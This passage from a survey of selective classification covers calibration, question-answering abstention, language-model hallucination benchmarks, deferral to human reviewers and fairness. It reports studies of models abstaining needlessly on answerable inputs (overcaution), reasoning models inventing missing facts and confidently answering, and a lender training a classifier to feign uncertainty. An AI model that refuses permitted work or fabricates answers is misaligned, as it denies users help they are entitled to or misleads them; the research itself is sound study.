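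Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference between the networks mainly to how their features are arranged. In the convolutional network with many classes, the features of each class lay close to a single centre, so an input far from every centre was probably new. The transformer kept more of the structure from its earlier training, and its class centres were less informative. They conclude that a network's features matter more than how sophisticated the outlier score is.

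Like Jaeger and colleagues, they removed ID errors from their OOD tests. Their results therefore show which score is best at each job, but not which one a hospital should use if it can use only one. Rankings also don't show how large the differences are, so the top method in a group can lead by too little to matter in practice.

Shin and Kim tested on ImageNet photos with shifted inputs from classes the network was trained on, and chose every setting using only ID data. They report that scores designed for OOD detection usually did worse than the MSP at finding errors, which is a different task from recognising unfamiliar inputs. Combining these scores with the MSP also added little, because the MSP already contained most of their class information. Their method, CANARY, removes the main directions of variation from an image's features, measures how unusual the remainder is for the predicted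 class, and combines this measure with the MSP.

CANARY matched or beat the MSP in 382 of 385 comparisons, measured by how far each method's AURC exceeded that of a perfect ordering. The gains were largest on natural shifts and where the MSP was weak, and small where the MSP was already good. With two versions of the same vision transformer, the AUROC rose by 0.42 points for one and 0.08 for the other. A measure of unfamiliarity can therefore help a little on known classes too, but these tests did not mix in inputs from new classes, such as nodule scans.

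### Calibration and the order of answers

Since most mixed tests depend on the order of the answers, a better-calibrated classifier may do no better on them. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, explain why by comparing a classifier's ordering of its answers with a perfect one. A perfect ordering puts all the right answers first, so a classifier that is right on 80% of inputs could answer 80% of them without an error. At 90% coverage, it would be right about 89% of the time. They call the difference between this ideal accuracy and the classifier's actual accuracy the selective classification gap.

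The gap has been shown to be at most the sum of several terms: inherent uncertainty in the labels, the classifier's failure to learn the best possible rule, mistakes in the ordering, and chance variation in a finite test set. In practice, imperfect training and distribution shift can add to the gap. Only the ordering term concerns which answers the classifier accepts first, and a rule that raises or lowers confidences without changing their order can't reduce that term.

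Many calibration methods are rules of that kind. Histogram binning gives every input in a range of confidences the same new value, and the resulting ties can even make the order worse. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using histogram binning for abstention.

Temperature scaling can change the order when there are at least three labels, because the probability of the top label depends on all the other scores as well. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs:

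| Input | Raw scores | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 2 | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

At T = 1, the classifier would answer input 1 first, but at T = 3 it would answer input 2 first. The order changes because input 2 has one close competing class, while input 1 has two that are further behind and gain more as the temperature rises. Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be rare and to have little effect, since the temperature has to be on the right side of the point where the two confidences cross.

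Their experiments on CIFAR-100, with a small convolutional network and two larger ones, support this. Temperature scaling improved the ECE of all three but left the selective classification gap almost unchanged. An ensemble of five networks reduced the gap most. Averaging several networks can lower the confidence of one answer and raise that of another, depending on whether the networks agree, so it can correct the ranking of answers by confidence in a way that a single temperature can't.

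They also trained a second network to predict the classifier's errors from its features. If this network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain information that is not reflected in its confidence. There was little of this information on CIFAR-10, but a good deal on CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car models, with or without temperature scaling. With the ensemble, there was little on any of the three datasets.

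Multicalibration, a stricter kind of calibration, would improve the order. It requires confidence to match accuracy within many groups of inputs as well as on average. Suppose a classifier gives 100 scans a confidence of 0.80 and is right on all 50 of the sharp ones but only 30 of the 50 blurred ones. It is calibrated on average, but a confidence of 1.00 for the sharp scans and 0.60 for the blurred ones would be calibrated within each group and would rank the sharp scans first. Rabanser and Papernot prove that if no predictor of this kind can improve on the classifier's own confidence, the ordering term must be small.

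But that result applies only to the distribution on which the developers measured the errors. The selective classification gap grew when Rabanser and Papernot corrupted CIFAR-10 photos more severely and when they tested a tumour classifier on tissue slides from another hospital. These inputs all belonged to known classes, so a better ranking could still have put correct answers first. Their framework does not cover streams that also contain inputs from new classes, which they leave to future work.

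## Question answering and language models: answer or abstain

In 2020, Kamath and colleagues compared calibration and caution on a mix of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, using questions about text instead of images. They tested two ways of deciding when a question-answering model should abstain. One used the model's own confidence, and the other used a second model that they trained to predict the first one's errors.

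### A reading model on mixed questions

The first model was BERT, a language model from Google. Kamath and colleagues trained it on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each answer is a stretch of words from the passage, so the model works like a classifier whose labels are all the stretches it could pick. It answered 81% of new SQuAD questions correctly.

Half of each test set came from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, based on sources such as news articles and web search results. The questions from the other collections were shifted known-class inputs, because their passages still contained the answers. BERT correctly answered 40% to 48% of the questions in four of these collections and 18% in the fifth.

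The second model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It predicted whether BERT's answer was right from seven numbers: the lengths of the passage and the answer, and BERT's five highest probabilities. It was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from an OOD collection other than the one in the test. A developer might similarly anticipate some unfamiliar questions but not the ones that users actually ask. The table gives averages over all 20 pairs of collections.

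| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's MSP | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| BERT's MSP, with the extra OOD data added to BERT's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD and the extra OOD data | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Outlier detector | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Perfect ordering of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

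The second model raised coverage at 80% accuracy by about 8 points, but the OOD data contributed only 2.4 of them. The rest came from having a second model, even one trained only on familiar questions. Without passage length as an input, coverage fell to 51.7%. Longer passages contain more possible wrong answers, and typical lengths differ between collections, so length also partly indicates where a question came from.

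### Why one threshold fails on a mixture

When BERT's confidence was 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% on unfamiliar ones. If the questions at this confidence were split evenly between the two kinds, BERT would get about 62.5% of them right. A developer who checked only this pooled figure would conclude that BERT was well calibrated, although its confidence would be about 20 points too low on SQuAD questions and 15 points too high on unfamiliar ones.

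A confidence threshold must accept all 100 questions or none. A rule that could tell the groups apart would answer only the 50 familiar ones and get 80% right. This explains the second model's advantage. At 80% accuracy, the MSP answered roughly 297 familiar and 185 unfamiliar questions out of every 1,000 in the test, while the second model answered about 379 and 182. Almost all the extra answers were to familiar questions, which the MSP had to reject in order to exclude unfamiliar ones with the same confidence.

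BERT appeared underconfident on familiar questions partly because of how its answers were scored. SQuAD has one correct answer per question in its training data but several in its test data. When Kamath and colleagues counted only one answer per test question as correct, BERT was well calibrated on SQuAD but still overconfident on other datasets.

The second model's advantage nearly disappeared when the test questions all came from SQuAD or all came from an unfamiliar collection. Within either group, BERT's confidence ranked the answers almost as well as the second model did, even where that confidence was too high.

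The outlier detector had the same inputs and training data as the second model, but predicted whether a question came from SQuAD instead of whether BERT's answer was right. It did worse than BERT's confidence because it couldn't identify the many unfamiliar questions that BERT answered correctly.

How much the second model helped depended on the OOD data. Training it on either of two collections based on web snippets helped with questions from the other, but no collection helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. If a developer had examples from the test collection, training BERT on them worked better than training a second model.

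Kamath and colleagues also tried both methods on SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage doesn't answer. Any answer to these questions is wrong, so they resemble inputs from a new class. Even with the best threshold, the second model handled only 54.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 53.1% for the MSP and 48.9% for always giving the most common response. Predicting which answerable questions a model will get wrong therefore differs from recognising unanswerable ones.

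### What is unfamiliar to a language model

A modern language model learns from much of the web, so a developer can't easily say which questions are out of distribution. A question may be worded like thousands in the training data but ask for a fact that appeared there once or never.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a result about such facts. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and a model that has only learned to predict text. If N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them that are facts appearing exactly once, then with 99% probability the model's error rate is at least

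s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where W is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, or 364 for birthdays. With s = 0.20 and N = 100 million, the bound is about 0.18 − δ. The reasoning uses an estimate due to Alan Turing: the share of facts seen once in a sample indicates how likely the next one is to be entirely new. The model can only guess at a new birthday.

The last term, δ, is a kind of calibration error. It compares the total probability the model gives to its more likely responses with how often those responses occur in the source of the training text. A model that closely matches that source has a small δ, so it must produce errors. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ can be large. This kind of calibration concerns which text a model produces, and developers can remove it through further training. The resulting chatbot could still state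 confidences that match how often it is right.

Other questions have no right answer to learn, or their answer changed after training. These are more like the nodule scans, because knowing the training text better wouldn't help.

A language model may also decline to answer a question because a safety policy forbids it, even if the model knows the answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) distinguishes such refusals, for example to explain how to make a nerve agent, from abstaining because confidence is too low. If a test counted both as abstentions, a developer could raise a model's score by making it refuse more dangerous requests, without making it better at recognising what it doesn't know. Ravikumar would therefore leave safety refusals to separate benchmarks. The studies below concern abstaining for lack of knowledge or evidence.

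### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions that call for abstaining. Its 20 datasets contain answerable questions as well as more than 35,000 that call for abstaining. Some of these have no known answer, rest on a false premise or ask for a personal opinion. Others concern events after the model's training, leave out necessary facts or don't make clear what the user wants. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg, without stating the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues made further examples from existing maths and science problems by deleting the background and keeping only the final question.

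A response counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out what was wrong with the question. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the responses. It matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

Kirichenko and colleagues mainly measured recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. A model that always abstains has a recall of 100%, so they also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, which means the models' main error was answering when they should have abstained.

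Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similar average recall, although larger models usually do better on ordinary benchmarks.

Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. Abstention fell even on maths and science questions, the main subjects of such training. When they let one of the reasoning models, s1.1, reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed flat or fell. It often invented information missing from the question and then solved the problem.

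A likely cause is that reasoning training often rewards a correct final answer but doesn't reward recognising that there isn't one. Checkpoints of another model, Tülu 3, support this, because abstention improved in most scenarios during the earlier stages of training and then declined after a stage that rewarded answers a computer could check. But two pairs are too few to establish how reasoning models behave in general, and results were mixed when Kirichenko and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1.

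The reasoning models' intermediate text often included doubts about the question before a definite answer, so the models had apparently detected a problem without acting on it. An instruction describing when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision, which means some of the failure came from what the models treated as an acceptable reply. However, most of these questions have no answer for anyone. As the SQuAD 2.0 result suggests, a model could do well on them and still be bad at recognising when it lacks the information to answer a question that does have an answer.

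### Scoring that makes abstaining worthwhile

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that this is why models keep guessing, and that developers should change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding new tests for false answers. In a later review of ten popular benchmarks, Kalai and colleagues found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

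OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page about the same work, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns show what each model's score per 100 questions would be with 1 or 3 points deducted for each wrong answer.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
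| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The o4-mini model is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but a penalty of just 0.05 points per error would reverse their order. With a penalty of a full point per error, both would score lower than a system that never answers.

By Chow's rule, a model that faces a penalty of L per error should answer only when its chance of being right is above t = L/(1 + L). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

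Without a stated rubric, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions and got 16.0% right. When instructed to answer everything, it abstained on 1.5% and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Its earlier abstentions had lowered its accuracy score, although it could answer at least as many questions correctly as o4-mini.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method for reducing errors on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives the results without a stated rubric as percentages. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the reported scores with and without a penalty.

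| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed a third to two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, which would give a company competing on accuracy a reason not to use it. When the rubric was stated, the check improved the score at every penalty, including zero, where the model used it to pick the better answer instead of abstaining. Without the check, all four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

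Calibration error can't replace a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that gives only wrong answers, each with a stated confidence of 0%. Its calibration error is zero, but a user who ignores the stated confidence gets only false answers. A model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error.

Any single penalty also reflects a judgement about how bad errors are. Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. GPT-4o had the second-highest accuracy (38.2%) and Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest (5.1%). But with a penalty of 1, Haiku ranked above GPT-4o because it answered only a quarter of the questions. With a penalty of 2, Haiku came second, and o1-preview dropped from first to fifth. A system that always abstained would have outscored all eight models at either penalty.

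Such a system is useless, so Ravikumar proposes reporting scores over a range of penalties. A model beats constant abstention exactly when its accuracy on the questions it attempts is above t, so the range shows how heavily errors can be penalized before the model is no longer worth consulting. Ravikumar also considers the objection that developers have already made models abstain better through further training, without changing benchmarks, and replies mainly by citing the decline in abstention after reasoning training. That decline shows that some training reduces abstention, but it is weak evidence that training cannot improve until benchmarks do.

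### Whether models follow a stated threshold

An open rubric works only if the model compares its chance of being right with the threshold. Moon (2026) tested whether models do this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers both well-known and obscure subjects. Some prompts stated only the scoring rule, while others added an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

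| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a large effect on abstention, but the threshold had almost none. Without the line, a stricter threshold made the models abstain slightly less. On 40% of the questions, one version declined at one threshold but answered at a stricter one. A model that applied the rule to a fixed estimate of its chance of being right would never do this. In eight other open models, some with 32 billion parameters, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than 5 percentage points when the prompt included the line.

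Moon then gave the models the missing estimate, the probability that a proposed answer was right, along with the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models scored 0.31 and 0.46, but this ability barely affected their decisions about their own answers. The lack of an estimate therefore doesn't fully explain why the models ignored the threshold.

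With the extra line, the final version of the model OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 50%. When Moon made it answer those it had declined, it got 32% of them right, or about 155. Declining them all was better than answering them all, since fewer than half of the answers were right. But the model could have done better still by answering only the questions it was likely to get right.

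Moon did this with a threshold outside the model. Moon had the model answer, then asked it in a fresh prompt whether that answer was correct. Moon used the probability the model gave to "correct" as its confidence, after recalibrating it on labelled answers. At a threshold of 50%, this method answered 46% of the questions on average, and 71% of those answers were right. When the models decided for themselves with the extra line, they answered only 7%, and 82% of those answers were right. On the rubric's scale, where a right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0.5, the outside threshold scored 0.092 points per question more than always abstaining, while the models' own decisions scored 0.025 more. At a threshold of 75%, the two methods did about equally well.

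The recalibration used labelled questions from the same two collections as the test. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA alone and tested on PopQA, 29% of the answers passed the outside threshold of 75%, but fewer than 75% of these were right, so the method scored below always abstaining. When calibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the method abstained too often but still beat the extra line at a threshold of 50%.

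Training a model to follow thresholds had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 to abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 17% of the questions at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5, although the lower threshold should have led to more answers. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, this version answered 93% of the questions at 0.75.

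These were small models, and the four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more at higher thresholds. Larger models can still abstain far too often. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the researchers told models to answer four-option questions only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. Moon reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. Even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so the model should have answered every question.

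### Too much and too little caution

A model can also abstain too often on one kind of input and too rarely on another. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tested ten models that process video, sound and text together. Each example began with video, sound and text about the same thing, such as a barking dog, and a factual question about it. The researchers then replaced one, two or all three of these inputs with material about something else.

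When one original source was left, human judges found that the evidence still supported an answer in at least 96% of cases, but the models often abstained. When none was left, the judges considered abstaining right in about 98% of cases, but two of the models abstained less than 20% of the time when asked to answer directly. The models' confidence stayed between about 60% and 100%. Asking them to reason step by step brought most of them closer to the human judgements, but Gemini 2.0's abstention rate with no original source fell from 81% to 51%.

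In tests of instructions for robots, the main problem was that models abstained too rarely. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) covers 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction. The six leading models it tested abstained on 41.3% of the tasks that referred to a missing object, but on only 2.6% of those where the instruction could mean more than one object. Larger models in the GPT-5.4 family were hardly better than smaller ones, and more reasoning didn't help, possibly because it led the models to construct a plausible plan for a task they should have declined.

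## When abstaining is worth its cost

Whether a classifier abstains too much or too little depends on how bad an abstention is compared with an error. A short calculation shows when abstaining is no longer better than predicting.

### The break-even cost

Suppose a classifier receives 900 ID inputs and 100 OOD inputs from new classes. It is right on 90% of the ID inputs, so if it answers everything, it makes 90 errors on ID inputs and 100 on OOD inputs. The developer then adds a gate, an outlier detector that refuses 5% of ID inputs and 60% of OOD inputs. The gate refuses ID inputs at the same rate whether the classifier would have been right or wrong.

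The gate therefore rejects 45 ID inputs, on which the classifier would have made 4.5 errors on average, and 60 new-class inputs, all of which it would have misclassified. This reduces errors from 190 to 125.5 but adds 105 abstentions. The gate is worth using if an abstention is less than 64.5/105, or about 0.61, times as bad as an error.

This break-even cost is the share of refused inputs that the classifier would have got wrong:

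c* = [(1 − π)·a·e_ID + π·b·e_OOD] / [(1 − π)·a + π·b]

Here a and b are the shares of ID and OOD inputs that the gate refuses, e_ID and e_OOD are the classifier's error rates on ID and OOD inputs, and π is the share of all inputs that are OOD. Chow's rule makes the same comparison one input at a time. The table holds the gate and the ID accuracy fixed and varies the rest.

| OOD inputs | OOD share | Classifier right on OOD inputs | Errors without gate | Errors with gate | Abstentions | Break-even cost |
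|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 10% | 0% | 190 | 125.5 | 105 | 0.61 |
| New classes | 1% | 0% | 109 | 98.1 | 55.5 | 0.20 |
| Shifted known classes | 10% | 45% | 145 | 107.5 | 105 | 0.36 |
| Shifted known classes | 10% | 80% | 110 | 93.5 | 105 | 0.16 |

With 1% new-class inputs, 49.5 of the 55.5 refusals are ID inputs, most of which the classifier would have got right. The accuracy in the third row is roughly what Kamath and colleagues' question-answering model had on most unfamiliar collections. In the fourth, the classifier does nearly as well on OOD inputs as on ID ones, so refusing them achieves little. For a hospital that considers a referral a fifth as bad as an error, the gate would be worthwhile in the first and third cases, make little difference in the second, and do more harm than good in the fourth.

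A gate that rejected inputs at random would have a break-even cost equal to the classifier's overall error rate, which is 0.19 in the first row and 0.11 in the fourth. The outlier detector is much better than random in the first row but only slightly better in the fourth.

A gate with a good overall break-even cost can also be stricter than it should be. In the earlier stream of 1,000 scans, a confidence threshold of 0.80 cut errors from 200 to 72 with 200 abstentions, a break-even cost of 0.64. Raising the threshold to 0.95 prevented 50 more errors with 250 more abstentions, or 0.20 errors per additional abstention. If an abstention costs 0.3 of an error, the total cost is 200 without a threshold, 132 at 0.80 and 157 at 0.95. The hospital should therefore use 0.80, although 0.95 is still better than no threshold.

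### Errors that cannot be undone

When an error is a thousand times as bad as an abstention, the gate is worthwhile in every row of the table. At that ratio, Chow's rule says the classifier should also abstain on any ID input where its chance of error is above one in a thousand.

Some errors can't be made up for later, so a large penalty understates how bad they are. Plaut illustrates this in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't learn which is which by trying them, since the first wrong try is final. Most learning algorithms with guarantees rely on trial and error, so they assume that an agent can recover from any mistake.

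Plaut argues more broadly that developers should expect unfamiliar inputs and plan for them. More varied training helps, but it can't cover everything, and the world keeps changing. Kalai and Kanade give the example of lung scans with signs of COVID-19, which could not have appeared in training data from before 2019.

Plaut argues that training cannot ensure a system always generalises correctly, because the training data sometimes leave the right behaviour open. If a robot learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and now finds a vase there, it cannot tell from its training data whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. People cannot check every action, because there will be too many systems and humans respond too slowly. An AI supervisor could misjudge the same situations. Plaut concludes that a system should recognise when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation,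 ask for help, and do something safe until help arrives.

Plaut and colleagues proved that this can work in principle. Their agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm but asks a mentor when its situation is unlike anything it has seen before. Over time its average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero, even if some errors are irreparable. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, which Plaut calls unrealistic, and that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

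In practice, the hard part is recognising an unfamiliar situation. Plaut describes tests with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. They let the agent hand over to a mentor, but using several established OOD detectors to decide when to do so worked no better than handing over at random. Plaut suspects that a small object in a new place is too subtle a change for these detectors, like a nodule in a chest scan. Handing over when the probability of the agent's preferred action fell below a threshold worked better, but only moderately well.

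Tests with language models were more encouraging. Twelve models carried out 144 simulated tasks with software tools, and another model scored the results for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. Telling the models to quit if they couldn't rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Just mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. No prompt urged safety without also offering the option to quit, so some of the gain may have come from the reminder to be safe.

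### When the fallback fails

The calculation so far assumes that the radiologist is always right, but radiologists also make mistakes. Suppose the radiologist is wrong on 5% of ID scans and 20% of OOD scans. The 105 referrals in the first row of the table then produce 14.25 errors, so the gate prevents 50.25 errors instead of 64.5. A referral is now worthwhile only if its time and trouble count for less than 0.48 of an error. In the fourth row, the classifier would have made 16.5 errors on the refused scans, only slightly more than the radiologist's 14.25, so the threshold falls to 0.02.

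A reviewer's error rate also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) adapts deferral to changes in human performance from fatigue and other causes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) bases the decision to refer a case on both the case itself and how many cases the person has already handled. Its training also sets upper and lower limits on the person's share of the work.

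Reviewers can also run out of time. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) treats them as a queue, which stays stable only if

(inputs per hour × share refused) / (reviewers × cases each clears per hour) < 1

Suppose 100 scans arrive every hour and two radiologists can each read six referrals in that time. With 10% OOD scans, the gate refers 10.5 scans an hour, which the radiologists can manage. If the OOD share rises to 20%, it refers 16, and the backlog grows by four scans every hour. Each new referral then delays the others, so the cost of abstaining rises with the load. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes this effect in its model of deferral. It proposes tolerating a higher error rate so that the system abstains less.

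Something similar happened to Waymo's driverless taxis during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes send a request for confirmation that this is safe. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to congestion. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the taxis were blocking one another and suggests that remote assistance may struggle to clear such a jam if it handles each car separately. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo planned an update to let the cars cross junctions with dark signals "more decisively", which presumably means with fewer requests.

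Plaut acknowledges that asking for help may become impractical when there are too many systems per supervisor. He argues that nobody should deploy a system in a high-stakes setting if they can't supervise it at least partly, but he expects commercial pressure to deploy such systems anyway. He and a colleague therefore also studied an agent that has no mentor but can always take a safe action with a reward of zero. It starts by exploring slightly unfamiliar situations and always abstains in very unfamiliar ones. They proved that its average reward approaches the best possible, provided that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution and rewards don't drop suddenly as situations become less familiar. It is also a strong assumption that a safe action is always available. A robot can probably stop making coffee without doing any harm, but a taxi might cause harm by stopping at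 a junction.

### Who bears the cost

The break-even cost averages over all inputs, and abstention can help on average while making matters worse for some people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five datasets known to contain misleading cues (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, 2020). For example, patients with pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) often have a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to rely on the tube. It then tends to miss the effusion in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed and untreated.

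Jones and colleagues divided each dataset into groups by true label and misleading cue, trained ordinary networks without telling them the groups, and applied one confidence threshold to everyone. As the threshold rose, average accuracy improved on all five datasets. The accuracy of the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy before any abstention, behaved differently:

- In classifying hair colour in photos of celebrities, it fell.
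- On chest X-rays, online comments, and waterbirds and landbirds, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- In judging whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered half of all inputs. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them widened from 12 points to 20.

Each classifier was also compared with a reference that gives the same number of right and wrong answers at each threshold but picks them at random, regardless of group. The classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group, so their abstentions favoured the groups that were already better off.

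Signed confidence helps explain why. It is the classifier's confidence in an answer, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the answers whose signed confidence is closest to zero. The table assumes that signed confidence in each group follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the classifier answers only when its confidence is at least 1.

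| Average signed confidence | Accuracy without abstaining | Accuracy with abstaining | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

In the last group, confident answers are wrong more often than less confident ones, so abstaining lowers accuracy. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the normal, a stricter threshold raises accuracy in groups where accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it in groups where accuracy starts below 50%.

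Their remedy was to make the groups more equal before any abstention by training with group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. With networks trained this way, abstaining improved accuracy in the worst group at a rate close to the reference. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and developers often don't have these labels.

Groups can also differ in how often they get an answer. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) reports that the language model Haiku, asked to classify voters' race from their names, gave no label for three quarters of Black voters and 67.5% of White voters, but for 29.4% of Asian voters and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. If a sample had equal numbers of each group, Hispanic and Asian voters would be half of the sample but 73% of the labelled voters. A researcher who used only the labelled voters would get biased results even if every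 label were right.

Not every system shows such gaps. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a system that predicts students' answers abstained on about 20% of them. The rate was 19–22% for every gender category, but it rose from 15–18% among younger students to 22–29% among older ones. The paper doesn't classify the age difference as unfair, because it found no group with more abstentions than the difficulty of its questions would explain.

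Changing the confidence score can make abstention rates more even across groups, but sometimes with a serious drawback. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three networks trained on images and text. They first used the difference between the two highest raw scores as the confidence score, then switched to the highest raw score alone. On the two-class bird photos, the difference ranks inputs in the same order as the MSP. They set thresholds so that the networks answered about 80% of inputs, and measured the coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus the coverage of the least-answered group. The second dataset, NICO++, shows 60 kinds of object in six settings, and the settings served as the groups. The table gives the effect of the switch in percentage points.

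| Dataset | Network | Coverage gap | Overall error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | OpenAI CLIP | −9.1 | +2.3 | −2.0 |
| Birds | LAION CLIP | −17.9 | +1.9 | −0.3 |
| Birds | SigLIP | −9.4 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| NICO++ | OpenAI CLIP | +0.3 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| NICO++ | LAION CLIP | −2.6 | +4.1 | +6.6 |
| NICO++ | SigLIP | −4.3 | +3.9 | +6.6 |

On the bird photos, the original score partly reflected whether the bird matched its background, so the classifier abstained on many waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The switch greatly reduced the gap in abstentions between groups but modestly raised overall error, and the changes in worst-group error were within the margin of error. On NICO++, the switch barely narrowed the gap and clearly raised errors. Sahoo and colleagues note that adding random noise to a score also evens out abstentions, because pure noise would spread them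 equally across groups. For OpenAI CLIP on NICO++, adding noise to the original score did at least as well as the switch on both the gap and overall error.

Other researchers build fairness into the decision to abstain. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier can't always meet certain fairness criteria if it has to answer every input. Abstaining can therefore make a system fairer. Other methods learn to balance abstentions across groups. According to the same paper, most of these methods rely on confidence scores or thresholds set by the user, and researchers usually check them only on broad groups, which can hide differences between smaller ones.

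### Abstaining as a pretext

An institution could also use abstention to turn people away deliberately. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, describe a lender that labels applicants it doesn't want as "uncertain" and sends them into a long review instead of rejecting them. They show that a lender can easily do this by training its classifier to have low confidence on the targeted group while still giving the right answers. In one test on loan data, they trained a classifier toward a confidence of 0.60 in the right answer for people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan. Accuracy within this group stayed at about 94%, so an audit of accuracy would not have detected the manipulation.

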